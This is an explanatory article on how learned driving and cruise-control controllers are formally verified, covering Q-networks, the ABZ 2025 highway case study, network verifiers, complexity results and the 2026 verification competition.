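# Verifying AI controllers whose behaviour is computed only at run time

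## What does a learned controller run, and when is its behaviour fixed?

A controller receives observations of a physical or simulated system and chooses the next action. Thermostats and car cruise controls are examples. In a conventional controller, engineers write the rule explicitly, such as "brake if the car ahead is closer than 40 metres". Anyone can read that rule in the program, and computer scientists have methods, called formal verification, for proving from the program's text how it will behave before it is run.

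A learned controller computes every action from the weights of a neural network instead of following a rule of that kind. The weights are thousands of numbers, which a training procedure adjusted until the network's outputs scored well in a simulator. Ordinary inference code loads the weights and does the arithmetic, but the weights determine whether the car brakes at 40 metres, at 25, or at a distance that varies with the speed of a third car. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) surveys the young field of verifying such controllers.

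### The control loop

A controller and its environment form a closed loop. The controller receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the controller, changes in response and yields the next observation. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training considered here, the environment also returns a reward, a number that grades what has just happened. Over many practice runs, the controller derives a policy from these rewards (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*). A policy is the mapping from observations to actions that the trained controller carries out.

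The usual mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent tries to maximise, on average, the discounted sum of its future rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, a collision penalty that comes ten steps after the first reward counts for about 35% of its full value.

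Much of the theory relies on the action value q(s, a), the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If the agent knows the best possible action values, its best policy is to take the action with the highest value in every state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values from experience, and its original form stores them in a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Landers and Doryab point out that such tables soon become impossible to store, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states and most robots have a continuum of them.

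A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns an estimated value for each available action. Suppose that during training the network gives 7.0 for an action, the agent takes it and receives a reward of 0.8, and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 7.5. With γ = 0.9, the revised estimate is 0.8 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.55, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to move the output towards 7.55. Every observation runs through the same weights, so the adjustment also changes the values for situations the agent has never met. This sharing lets the network generalise, but it also means that no one can identify a single weight that holds the rule for a given situation.

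### The highway agent

Michael Leuschel, Fabian Vu and Kristin Rutenkolk set a controller of this type as the case study for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. The controller drives a car among other cars on a simulated highway, and the task is to make its driving safe. Several groups worked on it with quite different tools. For example, *On the road again safely* (2025) uses statistics to study how the controller performs under disturbances.

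The case study comes with agents trained by deep Q-learning, as Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues report in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. This fits the simulator's documentation, HighwayEnv's *Agent Examples*, which describes a DQN agent whose neural network represents the action values. There is a base agent and an adversarial agent for a single-lane road, and another such pair for a road with several lanes. Training penalised the base agents for collisions and rewarded them for high speed and keeping right, while it rewarded the adversarial agents for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes.

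The agent chooses an action once per second, or twice per second in half of the experiments that Bombarda and colleagues ran. It has five actions: FASTER, SLOWER, IDLE, LANE_LEFT and LANE_RIGHT. On a single-lane road, only the first three are available. The agent observes its own car and the four closest cars in front, up to 200 metres away. Each of these five cars is described by five numbers, which are a flag for whether the car is present, its position along and across the road, and its speed in both directions. This makes 25 inputs. The simulator scales them to lie between −1 and 1 and gives the other cars' values relative to the agent's own, so a car 42 metres ahead appears as 0.21. The observation leaves out cars behind the agent and any fifth car in front, so it does not cover the full state of the road.

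The names of the actions are a little misleading. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) found in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that the supplied agents' actions do not set the acceleration, although the written specification says they do. They move a target speed up or down in steps of 5, and a simple low-level controller then brings the car to the target. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, SLOWER lowers the target to 15, but the car still speeds up because it is below the new target.

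### One decision, step by step

When an observation arrives, the inference code feeds its 25 numbers to the first layer of units. Each unit multiplies each input by a separate weight, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. A second layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The last layer also computes weighted sums but keeps negative ones, producing one number per action. The code then picks the action with the largest number. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, from another group that worked on the case study, describes this step as producing a ranked list of actions, the first of which the car would ordinarily execute.

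The networks are small by current standards. One that Prebet and colleagues trained for the single-lane road has 25 inputs, two layers of 256 units and three outputs. It has about 73,000 weights and needs nearly as many multiplications per decision, which any computer can handle easily.

An invented example shows how such a choice can depend on a small difference in one input. Every input is fixed except the distance to the car ahead, and x is that distance divided by 200. Only one unit reacts to the change. Its output is h = max(0, 4.15 − 20x), and the last layer subtracts 2h from the value of FASTER, h from the value of IDLE and 0.4h from each of the others. At 42 metres the sum inside the unit is −0.05, so h is zero. At 41 metres h is 0.05, and at 40 metres it is 0.15.

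| Action | Value at 42 m | Value at 41 m | Value at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTER | **7.31** | **7.21** | 7.01 |
| IDLE | 7.15 | 7.10 | 7.00 |
| SLOWER | 7.12 | 7.10 | **7.06** |
| LANE_LEFT | 6.90 | 6.88 | 6.84 |
| LANE_RIGHT | 6.55 | 6.53 | 6.49 |

A two-metre difference changes the controller's output from FASTER to SLOWER, and algebra puts the switch at about 40.3 metres. The switch itself is fine, because any controller that must either speed up or brake has to switch somewhere, and the hand-written rule does so at 40 metres. But the number 40.3 does not appear in this controller's code or weights. It results from the controller's arithmetic and would change if the third car were going faster.

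### Why nobody can write the policy out in advance

Running the network on every possible observation and recording the actions is not a practical way to recover the missing rule book. Dividing each of the 25 inputs into just ten levels gives 10²⁵ cases, and a machine that evaluated a billion per second would need over 300 million years. The grid would also be far too coarse, because ten levels over 200 metres are 20 metres apart and the switch in the example falls within a gap of two metres.

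The count includes many cases that cannot occur or do not matter. On a single lane, for example, the sideways positions and speeds are all zero. But even with only a position and a speed for each of the five cars, at a more useful hundred levels each, 10²⁰ cases remain, which would take about three thousand years of computing.

So a learned controller's behaviour is fixed when training ends, but its individual actions are computed only at run time. The Düsseldorf group's page for a related model, HHU STUPS Group's *Highway Environment B Model*, gives a separate command for each stage. The first trains an agent and saves it, and the second loads the saved agent and runs it. After training, the weights no longer change, although some controllers go on learning in operation and so are never quite fixed. The frozen policy is a completely determined function, so the same observation will always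 lead to the same action. It determines each action in advance, as the formula x² determines the square of a number nobody has squared yet, but the code has to carry out the multiplications when an observation arrives to produce the action.

Training does not fix which observations the agent will receive. They depend on the other drivers and on the agent's own earlier actions, since a car that sped up a second ago now has a shorter gap in front of it. A whole drive is therefore harder to predict than a single decision, even when the controller is deterministic.

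### What verification means

It is sometimes possible to prove things about a set of cases even when nobody can list them all. Verification starts from a mathematical model of the system and a property, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. When it succeeds, it produces either a proof that the property holds in every case the model allows or a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the property. For a neural network f, Landers and Doryab write the typical property as the implication that if the input x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y.

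For the invented network, we can prove that the controller never picks FASTER when the car ahead is 40 metres away or less. Over that range x is at most 0.20, so h is at least 0.15. The value of SLOWER minus the value of FASTER is 1.6h − 0.19, which is then at least 0.05. SLOWER always has the higher value, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many distances between 0 and 40 metres. The proof does not require running the controller, but it does require the weights, so someone who could only feed in observations and watch the actions could not have written it.

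If we raise the limit to 41 metres, the property fails, with 41 metres itself as a counterexample. A tester who tried 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres would have seen four correct decisions and no sign of the failure. Unlike a test, a proof also covers the cases that nobody ran.

Slow driving can also make a controller look better in tests than it is. When Bombarda and colleagues let the supplied base agent drive alone on the single lane, at one decision per second, it completed 50 runs of 100 seconds without a crash. But it averaged only 0.97 kilometres per run, or about 35 kilometres per hour, on a highway. Avoiding a crash at that speed is fairly easy, and it is weak evidence of how the same network would perform in fast traffic.

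Prebet and colleagues provide the sharpest comparison. They changed the simulator's settings so that actions set the acceleration directly, as in the specification, and then trained their own agents. The network with 256 units per layer did not crash once in 1,000 simulated drives. They then used a verifier to check, for the case of a single car ahead, whether this network ever picks an action outside a set they had already proved safe. The verifier ran for 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network does. Those actions don't always lead to a crash, because the proof allows for the car in front braking at full force at any moment, which most drivers don't do. But when Prebet and colleagues started the simulator from sample points in those regions, with the car in front driving normally, they got 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. They suspect that the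 1,000 drives missed these crashes because the simulator starts from too narrow a range of situations, and they note that its other cars rarely brake hard.

Prebet and colleagues' change of settings also shows how much their guarantees depend on the model. They proved their results for a car that slows down when it brakes, and they state that the guarantees do not apply to the supplied agents, whose SLOWER can speed the car up. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the model describes only the first car.

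A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class with a proof or a counterexample. Safety depends on soundness, and many practical verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. Suppose one of them checks the 40-metre property by computing a separate range for each action's value. Over distances from 0 to 40 metres, h runs from 0.15 to 4.15, so FASTER lies somewhere between −0.99 and 7.01 and SLOWER between 5.46 and 7.06. These ranges overlap, and they leave out the fact that both values depend on the same h and fall together. The verifier therefore cannot rule out a distance at which FASTER has the higher value, and it returns "unknown" for a property that is true. A complete verifier would track this dependence and find the proof, but Landers and Doryab warn that for real networks the work can grow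 exponentially with the number of units.

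## Why does proving the program correct say so little about what the controller does?

An engineer might write the following braking rule for a single lane, with the distance to the car ahead in metres:

```
if distance < 40:     return SLOWER
else if distance < 60: return IDLE
else:                  return FASTER
```

A safety property follows from the branches. The program returns FASTER only in the last branch, which it reaches only when both tests have failed. So whenever it returns FASTER, the distance is at least 60 metres. The proof covers every distance because each branch has a condition under which it runs.

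The proof assumes the distance is an ordinary number. When a sensor fails, software may store the reading as "not a number", a special value for which both of these comparisons are false. The program then falls through to the last branch and speeds up without a distance reading. A verifier that models computer arithmetic would report this as a counterexample, and one extra line at the top of the program would fix the problem.

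The inference code of a Q-network looks quite different:

```
h1 = relu(W1 * observation + b1)
h2 = relu(W2 * h1 + b2)
q  = W3 * h2 + b3
return the action with the largest value in q
```

The W's and b's are tables of weights and constants, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Nothing in this code concerns distance or braking. A tiny version with one input, one unit and two actions shows the consequence. The input x is the distance divided by 200, and the unit computes h = max(0, 1 − 4x). In weight set A, the value of FASTER is 7.1 − h and the value of SLOWER is 7.0 + h. Weight set B swaps the two formulas.

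| Distance | h | A: FASTER | A: SLOWER | Action under A | Action under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.6 | 6.5 | 7.6 | SLOWER | FASTER |
| 40 m | 0.2 | 6.9 | 7.2 | SLOWER | FASTER |
| 60 m | 0 | 7.1 | 7.0 | FASTER | SLOWER |

The controller runs the same program under set A and set B. Under set A, it brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than 47.5 metres. Under set B, it accelerates in exactly those situations and brakes on an open road.

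A network of any size returns a given action for a given observation if the weights in its last layer are all zero and the constants are 1 for that action and 0 for the others. A proof from the code alone must hold for all weights and all observations, so it can never rule out any action in any situation. The safety of the controller is a claim about all observations but only the one set of weights that training produced.

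### What a proof about the inference code covers

Some properties of the inference code are still worth proving. One is memory safety, meaning the program never reads or writes outside its own data. If the code is written for 256 units per layer and someone loads a file with 128, a program that doesn't check the size will read whatever comes next in memory and treat it as weights. Another is the maximum decision time, which engineers can work out in advance because the network needs the same number of multiplications for every observation.

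A proof can also establish faithful evaluation, meaning that the code computes the function the weights define. Mistakes in evaluation can be as dangerous as bad weights. If the program forgets to divide distances by 200, a car 42 metres ahead enters the network as 42 instead of 0.21.

Faithful evaluation is harder to prove because computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of relu. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at an input of 15 to 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. The order of additions also changes the result slightly, and ONNX, a common file format for networks, does not fix that order, so the same network file can give different outputs on different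 machines.

In the tiny network above, such errors would move the switch at 47.5 metres by less than a millimetre. They matter more for proofs, because a verifier that calculates with exact numbers can certify a property that the running code violates. Manino and colleagues got some idea of how often exact results and code differ by translating networks from another competition into the programming language C. Verifiers using exact numbers had found violations of 208 properties, and all but two of these also occurred in the C version. That is reassuring, but the comparison couldn't detect violations that occurred only in the C version.

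They also tested eight leading software verifiers on network code, using 912 small programs that ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five of the verdicts they gave was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Most of them had improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, so these figures may not hold for long.

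### Checking the code and the network separately

One way around this is to verify the code and the network with different tools. Researchers did this for adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed or, behind a slower car, a safe gap. They first computed a safe set of states. Each state consists of the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. From every state in the set, some permitted acceleration leads to another state in the set. If the controller always picks such an acceleration, a car that starts in the set never leaves it, so it is enough to check one step from each state, however long the drive. In their model, the gap had to stay above 5 metres and above one second of travel, the car could brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, and the controller made a decision every 0.2 seconds.

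They then checked four controllers with CBMC, a bounded model checker, which explores every execution of a program up to a fixed length. Each check had a one-hour limit. Three of the controllers were conventional: a simple proportional rule, a nonlinear formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, and a model predictive controller, which plans a few steps ahead. CBMC verified the model predictive controller, which has more than 5,500 lines of code, for every safe set they tried, and found unsafe decisions in the other two conventional controllers. The fourth controller was a neural network with one hidden layer of 30 units, and CBMC ran out of time on every check of it.

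So the researchers split the job. They replaced the network with a stand-in of only 3 hidden units and used CBMC to check the code that loads and evaluates it for faults such as overflows and out-of-bounds reads, which took 10.5 minutes. They also ran the full network on a couple of individual states, at about a minute each. Then they checked the full network with Marabou, a verifier built for neural networks, which took about another minute and found counterexamples for every safe set. In each counterexample, the car ahead was braking at full force and the network braked slightly less than it could have.

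CBMC could not have found this fault in the stand-in, because the fault was in the weights of the full network. Because of the split, no tool examined the deployment code and the full network together except at the sampled states, and the researchers had to assume that the small network exercises all the same code. They also assumed perfect sensors. Two of the three conventional controllers failed too, so readable code isn't necessarily safe, but one tool was enough to settle directly whether it was.

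### Are the weights a program too?

The weights can be treated as part of the program. Engineers can write them into the source file as constants, as Manino and colleagues did to build their benchmark, and a proof about that file is then a proof about the controller. With the weights fixed, every question about a single decision has a definite answer, which a computer could in principle find given enough time.

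Program proofs rely on structure that the weights lack. Each branch in the braking rule tests the distance. Larger programs consist of functions, each with a job that someone can write down, so a verifier can prove things about the functions separately and combine the results. A network also has branches, since every unit outputs either zero or a positive number. But the single-lane highway network has 512 such units, which allows up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of on and off. Most of these never occur, but the code doesn't show which ones do. Nobody assigned a job to each unit either, so there are no intermediate statements about the units to prove.

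Two controllers in the cruise control study are mathematically similar, which makes them a good test of this reply. The model predictive controller consists of 348 linear formulas, each of which applies in its own region of states. The 30-unit network is also made up of linear formulas. With three inputs, its hidden units can be on or off in at most 4,526 different combinations, which is more than 348 but not enormous. CBMC finished checking the predictive controller, whose code lists its regions explicitly, but timed out on the network, whose regions are implicit in the weights. Marabou's one-minute check suggests that the difficulty depends a lot on the tool, since verifiers designed for networks make direct use of the linear pieces.

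Another option is to restore the missing structure. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that derives a simpler program from a trained network and proves the program safe. The proof does not apply to the network, which may do things the program never does, so the method runs both. It uses the network's action if that action is predicted to lead to a state inside the boundary established by the proof, and the program's action otherwise.

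### What access to the controller permits

Anyone can load the supplied highway agents and read the code that runs them, but that code contains no braking rule. People sometimes describe the whole problem by claiming that AI systems "do not expose" their controller code, which is false for these agents. The claim is true of a controller that its manufacturer sells as a sealed unit, but that secrecy would also be a problem for a hand-written rule.

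Engineers can prove results like the earlier one about the 40-metre limit when the weights are frozen and readable. The result holds as long as the weights and code stay the same, and engineers can compare files to confirm that a car is running the version they verified.

A tester who can only query the controller can find bad actions but cannot rule them out, however closely spaced the queries are. Suppose a tester queries the tiny network under set A at every whole number of metres and sees it brake at 30 and at 31. Three more units could be added to the network to raise the value of FASTER by 10 × [max(0, d − 30) − 2 max(0, d − 30.5) + max(0, d − 31)], where d is the distance. This extra term is zero up to 30 metres and from 31 metres onwards, but at 30.5 metres it equals 5, so the controller accelerates there. The results at whole metres would not change, and a narrower spike could be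 placed between the points of any finer grid in the same way.

The tester could close such gaps with a guaranteed limit on how fast the outputs can change. Manino and colleagues include networks built so that the output never changes by more than the input does. But the guarantee has to come from someone who knows how the network was built. Without it, the tester has only statistics and checks on the actions themselves, neither of which requires the network's weights. Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, uses both for a highway agent. The agent drives the simulation while a formal model determines which actions are safe, and statistical tests estimate how often things go wrong.

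A policy that changes during operation is even harder to verify, because a proof about its weights no longer applies after the next update. Some controllers keep their weights fixed but simulate several possible futures before each move, as a chess program does. They may choose differently when they have more computing time, but more of their behaviour is specified in the code. If the program discards every move that it predicts will end in a collision, a verifier can prove from the code that it does so, although the predictions may still be wrong.

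A guarantee for a learner can instead come from a component that restricts its actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to compute this component in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The method makes assumptions about the learner's inputs and outputs but few about its inner workings, so the guarantee holds however slowly the learning converges. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) applies a similar idea when the environment's behaviour is known only from logs, and limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state even under the worst controller.

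### Where should the proof go?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish proving that software correctly implements a learning algorithm from becoming confident that the agent will learn to do what its designers want. For the highway agent, such a proof would guarantee that training calculates each revised value correctly, such as the 7.55 in the earlier example, but not that the trained agent brakes.

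They are optimistic about verifying the underlying software, citing seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers have mathematically checked against a full specification. They are less optimistic about learning. The theory bounds how far a learned result is likely to be from the right one, but mostly under unrealistic assumptions, and the bounds require enormous amounts of data to be useful.

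In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) divide verification between design time and run time. Verification traditionally starts from a system that engineers know exactly, such as a C program or a circuit, and they doubt that this approach can be extended to a component that keeps learning. They would rather specify how a whole self-driving car should behave, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from other objects, than specify its neural network exactly. Designers would work out which assumptions about the surroundings guarantee that behaviour, and the car would check whether those assumptions hold as it drives. They also recommend a verified backup controller, because they consider it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make a self-driving car correct by design alone.

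A more radical option is to take the decisions away from the network. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, put high-level choices in an explicit agent program of beliefs, goals and plans. A highway version might have three yes-or-no beliefs: the car ahead is close, the left lane is free, and the right lane is free. One plan would choose SLOWER if the car ahead is close and neither lane is free. These beliefs have only eight combinations, so a model checker can try the program on all of them.

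Fisher and colleagues verified an agent for an unmanned aircraft against part of the official Rules of the Air. One rule requires aircraft approaching each other head-on to turn right. They proved that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that it is heading right. In a satellite program, a failed proof exposed a bug in which a new instruction arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to go to two places at once.

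These proofs concern what the agent believes. The usual property to prove is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) instead prove □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. If the sensors report a gap of 80 metres when it is really 20, a verified agent may accelerate into the car ahead. Dennis and colleagues accept this because they don't think anyone can model the real world completely, and they prefer to make the assumptions about it explicit.

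Adopting their design would also reduce performance. It uses neural networks only in the lower layer that carries out decisions, but the highway agent's network makes the decisions. The learned policy would have to be replaced with a hand-written one, which the network could at most advise. That is worthwhile when the right choices are easy to write down, as they are in the Rules of the Air, but less so when engineers turned to learning because they couldn't write a good strategy themselves.

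In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) propose keeping both kinds of component and using "relative verification", in which engineers verify the conventional parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. They consider this the best available option because they think nobody can verify the learned parts mathematically. That claim is too strong for small networks. Marabou produced a definite result for the cruise controller in a minute, and the 3.6-hour check of the single-lane highway network also produced definite results. Their view is more convincing for a network that recognises pedestrians in camera images because, as Seshia and colleagues point out, it is unclear what the formal specification would be.

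Relative verification also needs a definition of "correct" for the learned part, and Sifakis and Harel expect that definition to be probabilistic. A network that judges the gap once per second and is right 99.9% of the time will make a mistake about every 17 minutes on average, so the proof for the rest of the car has to allow for wrong inputs.

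## What can be proved about the trained network on its own?

The 40-metre proof was easy to do by hand because only one unit in the invented network mattered. For a network with hundreds of units, engineers use a network verifier such as Marabou. They give it a set X of observations and a set Y of unsafe outputs, and it checks whether any observation in X produces an output in Y.

For the single-lane highway agent, X might contain every observation in which the car ahead is at most 40 metres away. That car's scaled position then lies between 0 and 0.2, and the other inputs can take any value from −1 to 1. If FASTER is the forbidden action, Y contains every output in which FASTER has the highest value, including ties. Proving that the agent always brakes takes two such questions, one about FASTER and one about IDLE, since either could be chosen instead of SLOWER.

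This set X includes observations that can never occur, such as one in which the "second" car is closer than the first. A proof over all of X is still valid, but a counterexample may be one of these impossible observations.

X can also be very small. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. X contains all sensor readings within a fixed error of the true ones, and the question is whether any reading in X would make the robot drive forward.

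### Solving the constraints

Suppose an agent has one input x between 0 and 1 and two actions, and its network computes the following:

```
h1 = max(0, x - 0.5)
h2 = max(0, 0.5 - x)
Q_fast  = h1 + h2
Q_brake = 0.6
```

We want to know whether Q_fast is at least 0.6 for any x. Each unit is either on and passes its sum through, or off and outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and standard software solves those quickly. With two units, there are four cases.

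| h1 | h2 | Where this case applies | Q_fast | x needed for Q_fast ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x ≥ 0.5 | x − 0.5 | x ≥ 1.1 |
| off | on | x ≤ 0.5 | 0.5 − x | x ≤ −0.1 |
| on | on | x = 0.5 | 0 | none |
| off | off | x = 0.5 | 0 | none |

None of the four cases has a solution between 0 and 1, so the agent always brakes. If Q_brake were 0.45, the first case would only need x ≥ 0.95, and the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0.97, where Q_fast is 0.47.

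As Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, the solver looks for an input x that satisfies the formula "x is in X and the output is unsafe". "SAT" therefore means the property fails, and "UNSAT" means it holds.

The number of cases can double with every unit, so solvers try to rule out many at once. NeuralSAT, for example, uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique borrowed from logic solvers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When the solver finds that a partial combination of on and off units is impossible, it records the reason and skips every other combination that the same reason rules out.

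### Bounding and splitting

Bound propagation avoids the cases by pushing a whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. As x runs from 0 to 1, x − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so h1 lies between 0 and 0.5. The same steps give h2 the same range. Adding the two ranges puts Q_fast between 0 and 1, and subtracting 0.6 puts Q_fast − Q_brake between −0.6 and 0.4.

The agent brakes when this difference is negative, so the range does not show whether it brakes. The difference could reach the upper end of 0.4 only if h1 and h2 were both 0.5 at the same x, but h1 is 0.5 only at x = 1 and h2 only at x = 0.

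Splitting the input range at 0.5 solves the problem. For x from 0 to 0.5, h1 is always zero and h2 is at most 0.5, so the difference is at most −0.1. For x from 0.5 to 1, h2 is always zero and h1 is at most 0.5, so the difference is again at most −0.1. The difference is negative on both halves, which proves that the agent always brakes.

The right place to split, 0.5, isn't known in advance. Suppose the verifier splits at 0.3. It proves the left part safe at once, but on the right part h1 can reach 0.5 and h2 can reach 0.2, which gives an upper bound of 0.1. The verifier then splits the right part at 0.65 and gets upper bounds of −0.25 and −0.1. This procedure, called branch-and-bound, discards every piece that the bounds prove safe and splits the rest. It also tests individual points in case one is a counterexample.

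Better bounds reduce the need to split. The verifier can bound each unit by a straight line in x instead of a fixed range. Over the interval from 0 to 1, h1 is at most 0.5x and h2 is at most 0.5 − 0.5x. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels out, so Q_fast is at most 0.5. This proves the property without any split, because both bounds depend on x and the bound on h1 rises as the bound on h2 falls.

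Verifiers can split on the inputs, as above, or on whether a particular unit is on or off. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool called PyRAT that splits on inputs for small networks and on units for larger ones. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of each one even once would produce far too many pieces.

### Why some networks will always be hard

Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. According to *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026), Katz and colleagues claimed this in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange proved it in 2021. A problem is in NP if, given the right hint, someone can quickly check a "yes" answer. Here the hint is a list of which units are on, because a single linear program can then show whether there is a counterexample with exactly those units on.

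"Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be rewritten as a question of this kind. This can be shown with logic puzzles built from clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 for false or 1 for true. The formula 1 − max(0, c − a − b) equals 1 when this clause is true and 0 when it is false. If there are n clauses, one more unit computes max(0, sum of the clause values − (n − 1)), which is 1 only if all the clauses are true. With some extra units to keep the inputs at exactly 0 or 1, the network can output 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

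So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no verifier can settle every question about every network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Rounding the weights doesn't help. Alsmann and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-complete for networks that use fixed-precision numbers. In practice, engineers set a time limit, and the verifier sometimes reaches it without an answer.

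The result concerns the hardest networks of each size, and many others are much easier. The 2026 competition even included 100 networks built from random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known test for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units in six layers, five inputs describing the aircraft's state, and five outputs, one per advisory. The system follows the advisory with the lowest output, so the definition of Y must use "lowest" instead of "highest".

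Katz and colleagues introduced ten properties for these networks in 2017. Checking four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each gives 186 questions. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools settled all 186, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Some of that gain comes from hardware, since all three ran on machines with graphics processors.

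Splitting also matters a lot. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. It did better on counterexamples, finding 38 of 47.

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition with 13 tools. Eight teams had entered the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, and gave one incorrect answer. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 settled and no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

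These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
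| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGGNet-16, has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the single-lane highway network, but the questions about it concern only small changes to one given image, some of them to a single pixel. The vision transformers are about the size of the highway network and were much harder, partly because they use operations that can't be split exactly into linear pieces. Their benchmark also left out the questions that simple bounds could already answer. For the safety certificates, X is every state the system can be in, which is closer to what a controller needs, but those networks are tiny.

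The scores also depend on how the organisers check the answers. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but on most benchmarks nobody knows in advance which properties are true. The organisers can catch a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The people who proposed this benchmark had removed nearly all the questions with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

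Engineers who need a proof can also design the controller to be easier to verify. Mandal and colleagues trained a network to dock one spacecraft with another. They reduced each of its two hidden layers from 256 units to 20, replaced a curved activation function with ReLU, and had the spacecraft start within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. These changes kept the verification time reasonable, but the result covers a smaller problem than the original.

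### Which observations are unsafe, and how many?

When a property fails, an engineer can't judge from one counterexample how serious the failure is. If Q_brake in the small braking network is lowered to 0.45, the agent speeds up when x is at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. That is 10% of cases if every x is equally likely, but it may almost never happen if x is nearly always close to 0.5.

Probabilistic verifiers estimate or bound the share of inputs that violate a property, instead of requiring it to be zero. Early methods assumed a particular kind of input noise. Marzari and colleagues describe a newer method, PT-LiRPA, that combines linear bounds with probabilities and doesn't need that assumption. But it is hard to know which observations a controller is likely to encounter. A driving agent that tends to follow other cars closely will see far more short gaps than a random sample of observations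 would contain.

Enumeration methods go further and describe the unsafe observations, which in this example are the intervals [0, 0.05] and [0.95, 1]. They use branch-and-bound but also keep the pieces where every input is unsafe. Prebet and colleagues' list of 14,917 regions for the highway network is one such result. Engineers can use such a list to collect more training data where the network fails, or to block its actions there.

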